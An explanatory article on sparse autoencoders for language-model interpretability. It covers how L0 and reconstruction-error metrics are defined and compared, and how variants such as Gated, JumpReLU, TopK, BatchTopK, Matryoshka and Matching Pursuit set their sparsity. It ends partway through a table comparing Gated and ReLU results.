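# Sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders: how to judge comparisons at matched sparsity

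## What do L0 and reconstruction error measure in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites a vector of numbers from inside the language model as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or text inside brackets, since the raw numbers seldom do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the small open Pythia models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million directions on OpenAI's GPT-4.

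Papers on SAEs most often report two measurements, L0 and reconstruction error. *L0* is the average number of directions that the SAE uses for one token of text. *Reconstruction error* is the distance between the rewritten vector and the original. Using fewer directions makes the error larger, so researchers who propose a new variant of the SAE usually defend it by showing a smaller error at the same L0. The strength of that argument depends on the two measurements, and researchers define each of them in more than one way.

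### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector per token, called the *activation*. Most of the work described below uses the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

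Reading an activation entry by entry mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham and colleagues start from a proposed explanation called *superposition*: the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A model with more features than that has to let their directions overlap, and each feature then picks up some interference from the others. The model can afford this as long as only a few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, every activation $x$ has the form

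$$x = \sum_j a_j\, g_j,$$

where the $g_j$ are the directions of the model's features and almost all of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero for any given token. Nobody knows the $g_j$ in advance. An SAE is an attempt to recover them from a large pile of activations alone, a problem that statisticians and neuroscientists had already studied for images under the name of sparse dictionary learning.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

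For an activation with $d$ entries and an SAE with $n$ hidden units, or *latents*, Gao and colleagues write the standard form as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation, then takes the dot product of the result with each of the $n$ rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ to give each latent a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. A latent *fires* on a token when its entry in $z$ is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus the directions of the latents that fired, each multiplied by that latent's entry in $z$. The number of latents, $n$, is the SAE's *width* and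 is usually several times $d$.

Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for encoding and its transpose for decoding, so they detected and reconstructed each feature with the same direction. Gao and colleagues started training with the same arrangement but then let the two matrices change independently.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small, averaged over many tokens:

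$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ penalises firing more heavily, so fewer latents fire. Researchers would like to penalise the number of latents that fire, but they use the sum because small changes in the weights usually leave that number unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Halving every entry of $z$ and doubling every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing $\hat{x}$, so researchers hold the decoder directions to a fixed length, normally one. Several later variants replace the ReLU or the penalty with a rule that controls the count more directly.

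An SAE's loss has no term for whether a person can interpret its latents.

### Why sparsity costs accuracy

Take an activation that consists of three perpendicular directions of length one, with coefficients 3, 2 and 1:

$$x = 3u_1 + 2u_2 + u_3.$$

Suppose the mean activation is zero, so the offset plays no part, and the SAE's dictionary contains exactly $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. The squared length of $x$ is $9 + 4 + 1 = 14$. If only one latent can fire, the best choice is $u_1$ with a value of 3. This leaves $2u_2 + u_3$, with squared length 5, so 5/14 of the activation (about 36%) is unexplained. With two latents, only $u_3$ is left, and the unexplained share falls to 1/14 (about 7%). With three latents, the unexplained share is zero.

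The sparse codes here leave some reconstruction error even though the dictionary is perfect. Some of the error in a real SAE has the same cause, since the SAE may have learned the right directions but be unable to use them all within the sparsity limit. Some also comes from directions that the SAE got wrong or never found, and we can't tell from the total error how much comes from each source.

Error also falls as L0 rises in real SAEs. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small at a range of values of $\lambda$ and found that as $\lambda$ rose, the code became sparser and the error grew. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that predicts the error from the width and the number of active latents. For a width of about one million, it predicts an unexplained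 share of roughly 0.36 with 32 active latents and 0.28 with 128. About 0.20 of the 0.36 comes from a term that does not shrink with width. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activation may be unstructured noise, which a dictionary cannot describe efficiently.

Both ends of the curve are uninformative. Suppose the dictionary also held a latent that pointed along $x$. That latent alone would reconstruct the activation exactly, at an L0 of 1, but a reader would learn nothing about the three parts. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token can reconstruct everything by covering the space with latents, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". At the other end, any three perpendicular directions can reconstruct a three-dimensional vector, whatever they mean. Reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active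 latents approaches $d$, so Gao and colleagues restrict their formula to small numbers of active latents.

### The measures and their definitions

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in $z$, averaged over tokens:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\big[\#\{i : z_i \neq 0\}\big].$$

A lower L0 means a sparser code. L0 is an average, so it doesn't show how much the number of active latents varies between tokens. An SAE that fires 50 latents on every token has the same L0 as one that fires 10 on half the tokens and 90 on the rest. L0 also depends on what counts as active. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent only when its value exceeds a small cut-off, which gives a lower L0 than counting everything above zero if the SAE produces many tiny values. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that they corrected an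 error in their own L0 calculation. Their original code counted firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which would have made an L0 of 64 look like 68.

The plainest measure of reconstruction is the *mean squared error*, $\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. On its own it is hard to read, since its size depends on how long the model's activations happen to be. It also depends on whether the code sums the squared differences over the $d$ entries or averages them, a factor of 768 for GPT-2 small. Dividing by the variance of the activations removes both problems and gives the *unexplained variance*:

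$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Many papers abbreviate it as FVU, for fraction of variance unexplained, and *explained variance* is one minus this figure. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means that the SAE does no better than answering every token with the mean. It can go above 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, when the reconstruction is worse than that constant guess.

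*Feature Starvation* and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use a different formula for explained variance, computed from the variance of the error, $1 - \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j) / \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)$. Because variance ignores a constant, an SAE whose reconstruction missed by the same vector on every token would score perfectly under this formula but not under the one above. The learned offset should absorb most such errors on text like the training text, so the two formulas should usually agree closely, but they may not on unfamiliar text.

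*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, averaged over tokens. It is 1 when they point the same way, regardless of their lengths. For example, a reconstruction of half the right length, $\hat{x} = x/2$, has a cosine similarity of 1, but its squared error is a quarter of the squared length of $x$.

For the activation with coefficients 3, 2 and 1, the measures come out as follows.

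| Latents that may fire | Squared error | Unexplained share | Square root of that share | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/14 ≈ 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/14 ≈ 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All of these measures compare one vector with another, without testing how the error affects the language model's predictions. An error with a small squared length may still remove information the model uses to predict the next token, while a larger one may have no effect because later layers don't use the part of the activation it changes. To measure the effect, researchers splice the SAE into the model. They run the model on text, replace the activation at the chosen layer with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the prediction loss increases. This increase is called the *splice-in loss*.

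It comes in two forms. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the first form is the cross-entropy with the SAE in place minus the cross-entropy without it. The second form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original prediction $P$ and its spliced prediction $Q$, which takes in every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

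$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it can stay the same while the model's other probabilities change. KL is zero only when the two predictions are identical. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) uses the rise in cross-entropy as a percentage of the original cross-entropy.

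Splice-in loss and reconstruction error usually move together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between them when they held L0 fixed and changed only the width of the SAE. But the relation differs between SAE variants. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128 and the same squared error, their TopK variant gave a lower splice-in loss than the variants they compared it with. The two measures can even rank a pair of SAEs in opposite orders. Ghilardi and colleagues trained one SAE per group of neighbouring layers in Pythia-160M, with 128 active latents, and compared two ways of forming the groups. Grouping the layers by similarity left 0.108 of the variance unexplained and raised the model's cross-entropy by 6.01%. Evenly spaced groups left more variance unexplained, at 0.114, but raised cross-entropy by only 5.40%.

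### Why two papers' figures rarely line up

Two papers could report the same L0 for the same SAE but different unexplained variance, 2% in one and 25% in the other.

One possible cause is the order of averaging. The formula above *pools* the tokens by dividing their total error by their total variance. Ghilardi and colleagues write the ratio for a single activation and report its average. For example, a sample might have two tokens and a mean of zero. The first activation has a squared length of 1,000 and a squared error of 10, and the second has a squared length of 10 and a squared error of 5. Pooling gives 15/1,010, or 1.5%, which mostly reflects the long activation. Averaging the two ratios, 1% and 50%, gives 25.5%.

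That would be a curiosity if activations were all of similar length, but in many models they are nothing of the kind. Early layers write enormous values into a few entries at a few positions, often the first token of the text, and later layers use those positions as a place to direct attention that has nowhere useful to go. Delisle and Tan studied what these *massive activations* do to SAE scores. In the middle layers of the ten models they examined, between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (the direction in which the activations vary most). The unexplained variance then splits into two parts,

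$$U_{\text{total}} = w\, U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\, U_{\text{content}},$$

where $w$ is the share of the variance along that one direction, $U_{\text{PC1}}$ is the unexplained part of it, and $U_{\text{content}}$ is the unexplained part of everything else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes. The total is then the content error multiplied by $1 - w$, which can be a very small number. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in total and left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, a difference of about 890 times.

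Whether this affects a published figure depends on how its authors prepared the activations. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's entries and scale the activation to length one before passing it to the SAE or computing any error. A massive activation then counts the same as any other. Delisle and Tan scored one of OpenAI's released GPT-2 SAEs with and without this normalisation, so only the scale of measurement differed. The content error was 10.9 times the total error in the original space and 1.03 times in the normalised space.

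Leaving out the extreme tokens has a similar effect in some models. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position from Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so dropping the first token does not work for every model. Qwen Scope, a released set of SAEs for the Qwen models, was trained without activations of extreme length, but the cut-off was not stated. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8% of the activations at the layers they tested and lowered the ratio of content error to total error from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. Readers therefore cannot interpret a published score without knowing how those activations were handled.

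The length of the text samples also matters. Gao and colleagues used samples of 64 tokens, so one activation in 64 comes from the first token of a sample. Ghilardi and colleagues used samples of 1,024 tokens. If the massive activations occur on first tokens and have not been normalised, the shorter samples contain sixteen times as many per token.

These choices can reverse a ranking. Delisle and Tan trained one SAE on ordinary activations from Qwen-2.5-7B and another on whitened activations, which were rescaled so that the dominant direction no longer outweighed the others. Whitening cut the content error by 39.4% but multiplied the total error by 2.4, so the whitened SAE would look much worse if only the total were reported. Content error seems the better guide to what most people want from an SAE, since the dominant direction carries little information about the text. But the model depends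 on that direction, so splicing in an SAE that reconstructed it badly would harm the model's output.

The last source of confusion is whether the error is squared. Gao and colleagues, Delisle and Tan, and Ghilardi and colleagues all square it. For the same reconstruction, comparing lengths instead of squared lengths turns an error of 0.25 into 0.5, and the 0.07 left over by two latents in the table above into 0.27. An axis labelled "normalised reconstruction error" could mean either, so readers need the formula to tell which.

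### The trouble with "loss recovered"

Splice-in loss has a scale problem of its own. Few readers know whether a rise of 0.2 in cross-entropy is large, so many papers turn it into a percentage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark on which they scored more than 200 SAEs, give the usual formula for *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

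Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary cross-entropy, $H^*$ is its cross-entropy with the SAE spliced in, and $H_0$ is its cross-entropy with the activation set to zero. An SAE that leaves the cross-entropy unchanged scores 100%, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0%.

The score is flattering because its baseline replaces the activations with zeros. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so zeroing it halfway up the network deletes everything computed so far, including the identity of the current token. The model then predicts very badly, which makes $H_0$ so large that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, suppose the ordinary cross-entropy is 2 and the cross-entropy after zeroing is 12. An SAE that raises the loss from 2 to 2.5 still recovers 95%, even though that increase would be a serious loss of ability in a language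 model.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on this measure, which makes it look nearly lossless. But they also found that a language model would need only about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to reach the same loss as the spliced GPT-4. The two results are compatible because cross-entropy falls slowly as compute grows, so the last small improvements in loss take the most compute.

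Loss recovered ranks SAEs correctly when they share a model, a layer and a test text, because $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_0$ are then the same for all of them. But it makes the differences between them look small. An SAE at 99.1% adds half as much loss as one at 98.2%, yet the two points would overlap on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. Percentages from different layers or models are not comparable, because zeroing adds a different amount of loss in each. If a paper reports $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_0$, the reader can calculate the splice-in loss by multiplying the unrecovered percentage by the gap between them.

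## How do the main variants set their sparsity?

For every token, an SAE's encoder gives each latent a score, and each variant has a rule that sets most of those scores to zero. The rule determines which latents fire and what value each one contributes to the reconstruction. The ReLU SAE described above does both with a single operation, which distorts the values, and most later variants were designed to remove that distortion.

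The variants also differ in how much control the researcher has over L0. In some, the researcher chooses L0 before training, while in others the researcher chooses the strength of a penalty and measures the resulting L0 after training.

| Variant | A latent fires when | Its value is | The researcher sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | its score is above zero | the score | through the penalty strength λ |
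| Gated | its gate score is above zero | a second score | through λ |
| JumpReLU | its score is above its own learned threshold | the score | through λ, or through a target in the loss |
| TopK | its score is among the $k$ highest for that token | the score | directly, per token |
| BatchTopK | its score is among the highest in the whole batch | the score | directly, as an average |
| Matching Pursuit | it best fits what earlier latents left unexplained | its fit to that remainder | directly, as a number of steps |

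Matryoshka, another common variant, changes the training loss and takes its firing rule from one of the others.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' values. It stops weak latents from firing, as intended, but it also lowers the values of the latents that do fire, because a slightly smaller value reduces the penalty while making the reconstruction only a little less accurate.

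A case with one latent shows the size of the effect. Suppose the activation is $a$ times a direction of length one, the dictionary contains exactly that direction, and the latent takes the value $z$. The loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero. With $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 3 becomes 2.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero. The penalty reduces every active latent by the same amount, so weaker latents lose a larger share of their strength. This effect is called *shrinkage*, and Tibshirani described it in 1996 in the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty.

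Shrinkage makes the reconstruction worse than it needs to be at a given L0. In the earlier example, $x = 3u_1 + 2u_2 + u_3$, the smallest penalty that leaves two latents active is $\lambda = 2$. It sets the third latent to zero, but it also reduces the other two from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1. The squared error is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, or 21% of the activation's squared length, compared with 7% for the best code with two latents. The dictionary is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty.

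Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (NeurIPS 2024). They calculated the factor by which to multiply an SAE's reconstructions to minimize the error, and reported its inverse, $\gamma$. Without shrinkage, $\gamma$ is 1, and shrinkage lowers it. For ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-7B at layer 20, $\gamma$ was 0.77 at an L0 of 10.4 and 0.87 at an L0 of 46.4. A sparser ReLU SAE needs a larger $\lambda$, so its values shrink more.

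One remedy for shrinkage is to correct the latents' values after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a ReLU SAE trained on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the ReLU SAE and their own variant. Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of latents that fired on each token, then searched for the values that gave the smallest error. The values in ReLU SAEs tended to rise, as the derivation predicts, while those in TopK SAEs showed no such bias. This correction also closed only part of the gap. Both results suggest that the L1 penalty also harms the SAE during training, by leading it to worse directions or a worse choice of latents.

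The penalty also makes L0 hard to control. In the Gemma-7B runs at layer 20, a $\lambda$ of 0.00003 produced an L0 of 25.2 at one learning rate and 39.1 at another. To get a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 32, a researcher has to train several and pick the closest.

The L1 penalty normally requires decoder directions of a fixed length. Anthropic (2024) removed that requirement by multiplying each value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Shrinking a value and lengthening its direction by the same factor then leaves the penalty unchanged. Shrinkage remains because the penalty still grows with the value.

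### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE separates the choice of latents from the estimate of their values. Its encoder computes two scores for each latent:

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad m = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{mag}}.$$

Latent $i$ fires only if its gate score $\pi_i$ is above zero. Its value is then the magnitude score $m_i$, with negative scores set to zero. A second full encoder matrix would increase the number of parameters by half, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each latent the same encoder direction in both matrices, up to a learned scale. Learning two independent matrices did not improve results on GELU-1L.

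Training the gate takes some care. A gate is either open or closed, so a small change in its weights normally has no effect on the output and gives no gradient. The loss therefore works on the gate scores before the SAE turns them into yes or no:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the gate scores alone. With just these two terms, training would only push the gate to close. The third term counters this by measuring how well the positive gate scores reconstruct the activation when used as latent values. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without changing the decoder directions.

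The L1 penalty still shrinks the gate scores, but the final reconstruction uses only their sign. No penalty applies to the magnitudes, so the values that reach the decoder keep their full size. On the Gemma-7B residual stream at layer 20, $\gamma$ stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 for every Gated SAE with an L0 below 130. The researcher still controls L0 only through $\lambda$. The third term increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%.

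### JumpReLU: a threshold for each latent

Because the two scores of a Gated SAE share a direction, they rise and fall together. Asking whether the gate score is above zero is then the same as asking whether the magnitude score is above some cut-off. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the gate and learned the cut-off itself. If $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its threshold,

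$$z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU sets scores below a threshold to zero and passes scores above it through in full. The name refers to the jump in output at the threshold. A ReLU SAE can also filter out weak scores by lowering its encoder offset, but this reduces every strong score by the same amount.

The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of latents that fire. In the one-latent case, firing adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever the latent's value, so a latent that fires should do so at its true strength $a$, with no shrinkage and no error. Not firing adds $a^2$, so the latent should fire when $a$ is above $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For $3u_1 + 2u_2 + u_3$, any $\lambda$ between 1 and 4 keeps the values 3 and 2 intact and drops the 1, which gives the best possible code with two latents.

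The count gives no useful gradient on any single token, which is why earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got round this by considering the average loss over all tokens, which does change smoothly. If $\theta_i$ rises a little, the few tokens whose scores lay just above it lose latent $i$. Each of these tokens saves $\lambda$ in penalty, and its reconstruction error changes. The derivative of the average loss is

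$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \,\big|\, s_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of scores at the threshold, that is, how commonly scores fall there. The quantity $I_i$ is the error that silencing the latent would add. If that error averages less than $\lambda$, training raises the threshold, and if it averages more, training lowers it. In the one-latent case the two balance at $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, which agrees with the rule above.

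No batch contains a token whose score lies exactly at the threshold, so training estimates the derivative from scores within a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around $\theta_i$. The forward pass uses the real jump, while the backward pass replaces its useless derivative with one that is non-zero inside the window, a substitution called a *straight-through estimator*. A very narrow window catches few tokens and makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one includes tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001, on activations scaled to an average squared length of one. In their method, the penalty trains only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder weights learn from the reconstruction error alone.

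A JumpReLU SAE trained this way still reaches its L0 through $\lambda$. *Jumping Ahead* also describes a loss that aims at a chosen L0:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents. The second term penalises an SAE for firing too few latents as well as too many. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, SAEs trained with this loss ended close to their targets and had about the same error as SAEs trained with the plain count.

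Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), published in January of that year, contain a different recipe for training JumpReLU SAEs. It replaces the count with a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises almost in proportion to small values and then levels off at one. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had already proposed a tanh penalty on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its notes. A strong latent pays nearly the same charge whatever its exact value, so it gains almost nothing by shrinking. For one latent with the penalty $\lambda \tanh(z)$, the best value satisfies

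$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(1 - \tanh^2 z\big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 3$, this gives about 2.995, compared with 2.5 under L1. The penalty still shrinks weak latents, but its slope also gives training a usable signal. The recipe passes the gradient through the jump to the encoder weights as well as the thresholds. It also adds a small term that raises the scores of latents below their thresholds, so that they are less likely to stop activating permanently.

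The Anthropic note came without code or benchmarks. Most people ignored it, according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post announced that SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, now supports Anthropic's method, and urged researchers who had given up on JumpReLU to try it.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK has no sparsity penalty. The encoder scores every latent, keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. Apart from an auxiliary term that revives inactive latents, the loss is the squared error. Without a penalty on the size of the values, there is no shrinkage, so with $k = 2$ the example keeps its values of 3 and 2. Gao and colleagues took the idea from Makhzani and Frey (2013). They point out that TopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by token so that exactly $k$ latents pass.

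TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each token, so L0 is easy to set. It equals $k$ unless fewer than $k$ scores are positive, which is rare for reasonable choices of $k$. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much its activation contains. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and say they would rather constrain average L0.

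Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set the limit for a whole batch instead of for each token. For a batch of $b$ tokens, BatchTopK pools all the scores and keeps the $b \times k$ highest. Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 2$. The first token's highest scores are 5, 4 and 3, and the second's are 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK would keep 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one, which is still an average of two. In their experiments, with 4,096 tokens per batch, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The tokens with very few latents were mostly the marker at the start of a text, whose activation carries little information.

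Pooling creates a problem once training is over, because the latents that fire on one token depend on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold at inference. For each of a number of batches they record the lowest score that survived, which is 2 in the example, and they use the average of these as the threshold:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big],$$

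where $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ in batch $X$. From then on the SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all its latents.

The fixed threshold is equivalent to the batch rule only on average, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* calls it an equivalent form. It doesn't guarantee $k$ latents per token, and more scores will exceed it on text with unusually rich activations. Researchers therefore have to measure the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE in use, even though they chose $k$ for training.

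Changing the sparsity rule after training can also reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues replaced the TopK rule in trained SAEs with a fixed threshold. The two rules gave the same error as long as the threshold let through no more latents than the SAE had used in training, but the threshold gave higher error when it let through more. With ReLU SAEs, they found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then removing the weaker latents sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a strong penalty. The weak penalty shrinks the latents' values less, and removing the weaker latents then lowers L0.

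### Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit

The variants so far all train one dictionary as a single block. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. The researcher picks a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_J = n$, for example 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384. The encoder scores all $n$ latents and applies an ordinary firing rule, often BatchTopK. The decoder then reconstructs the activation several times, first from the active latents among the first 1,024, then from those among the first 4,096, and finally from all of them. The loss adds up the errors:

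$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \Big\| x - \Big(b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i \le m_j} z_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2.$$

The first 1,024 latents are used in every term of the loss, so they have to reconstruct the input passably on their own. This pushes them towards broad features that help on many tokens, and leaves narrower features to the later latents. An ordinary SAE does not order its latents this way, and training may split a broad feature among many specialised latents if that lowers the error.

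A Matryoshka SAE borrows its firing rule from another variant, and its L0 is set the same way as in that variant, with active latents counted over the whole dictionary. Training tries to reduce the reconstruction errors of the smaller nested dictionaries as well as that of the full one, so a Matryoshka SAE should normally leave more variance unexplained than a plain SAE with the same rule, width and L0. Its supporters defend it on the quality of its features.

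Matching Pursuit changes the encoder instead. Mallat and Zhang published the original algorithm in 1993 as a way to describe signals, and the SAE version learns the dictionary along with it. All the variants above score every latent once, against the whole activation. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time. It starts with a remainder $r_0 = x - b_{\text{pre}}$ and repeats two steps:

1. Find the latent $i$ whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the remainder, and give it the value $z = d_i \cdot r_t$.
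2. Subtract its contribution, so that $r_{t+1} = r_t - z\, d_i$.

When the directions have length one, each round lowers the squared error by exactly $z^2$. The researcher sets L0 by choosing the number of rounds, although L0 can be slightly lower if the algorithm picks the same latent twice. There is no penalty, so there is no L1-style shrinkage.

Matching Pursuit subtracts each chosen direction's contribution before choosing the next, which helps when directions overlap. Suppose the activation is $3u_1 + 2u_2$, and the dictionary holds $u_1$, $u_2$ and a near-copy of $u_1$ that has cosine 0.9 with $u_1$ and is perpendicular to $u_2$. Against the whole activation, these directions score 3, 2 and 2.7. A TopK encoder that used these scores with $k = 2$ would choose $u_1$ and its near-copy, and miss $u_2$. Matching Pursuit also chooses $u_1$ first, but after the subtraction only $2u_2$ remains,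 so the near-copy scores zero and the second pick is $u_2$. A trained TopK encoder can partly avoid this mistake because its encoder rows can differ from its decoder directions. Matching Pursuit is slower because each pick has to wait for the one before it.

In the Gated SAE experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, and kept the decoders. Decoders trained at an L0 of around 100 reconstructed better than decoders trained at around 10, even when the algorithm could use only 10 latents. So part of a very sparse SAE's reconstruction error seems to come from a poorer dictionary, which a stronger encoder can't fix.

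In an earlier Anthropic paper that Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite, Bricken and colleagues argue against strong encoders because a step-by-step search may find features that the language model itself could never read from its activations. An ordinary SAE encoder resembles a layer of the model, and a layer cannot run such a search. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave the question open, so a low error from Matching Pursuit could come from a search that is better than anything the model does.

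### The frontier results of 2024

To make the case for Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, the researchers who introduced them trained each variant at several sparsity settings and plotted its error against L0. This gives one *sparsity–reconstruction curve* per variant, and the best points on that curve form the variant's *frontier*.

**Gated against ReLU.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both variants on GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers (an MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token on its own). To make up for the higher training cost of the Gated SAEs, they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents, which on Gemma-7B meant 196,608 against 131,072. Their results tables contain pairs with almost the same L0. For Gemma-7B at layer 20, subtracting the model's own cross-entropy gives these splice-in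 losses:

| Activations | L0, ReLU | L0, Gated | Splice-in loss, ReLU | Splice-in loss, Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 28.0 | 0.486 | 0.251 |
| MLP output | 24.5 | 24.4 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Attention output | 18.7 | 18.7 | 0.0065 | 0.0040 |

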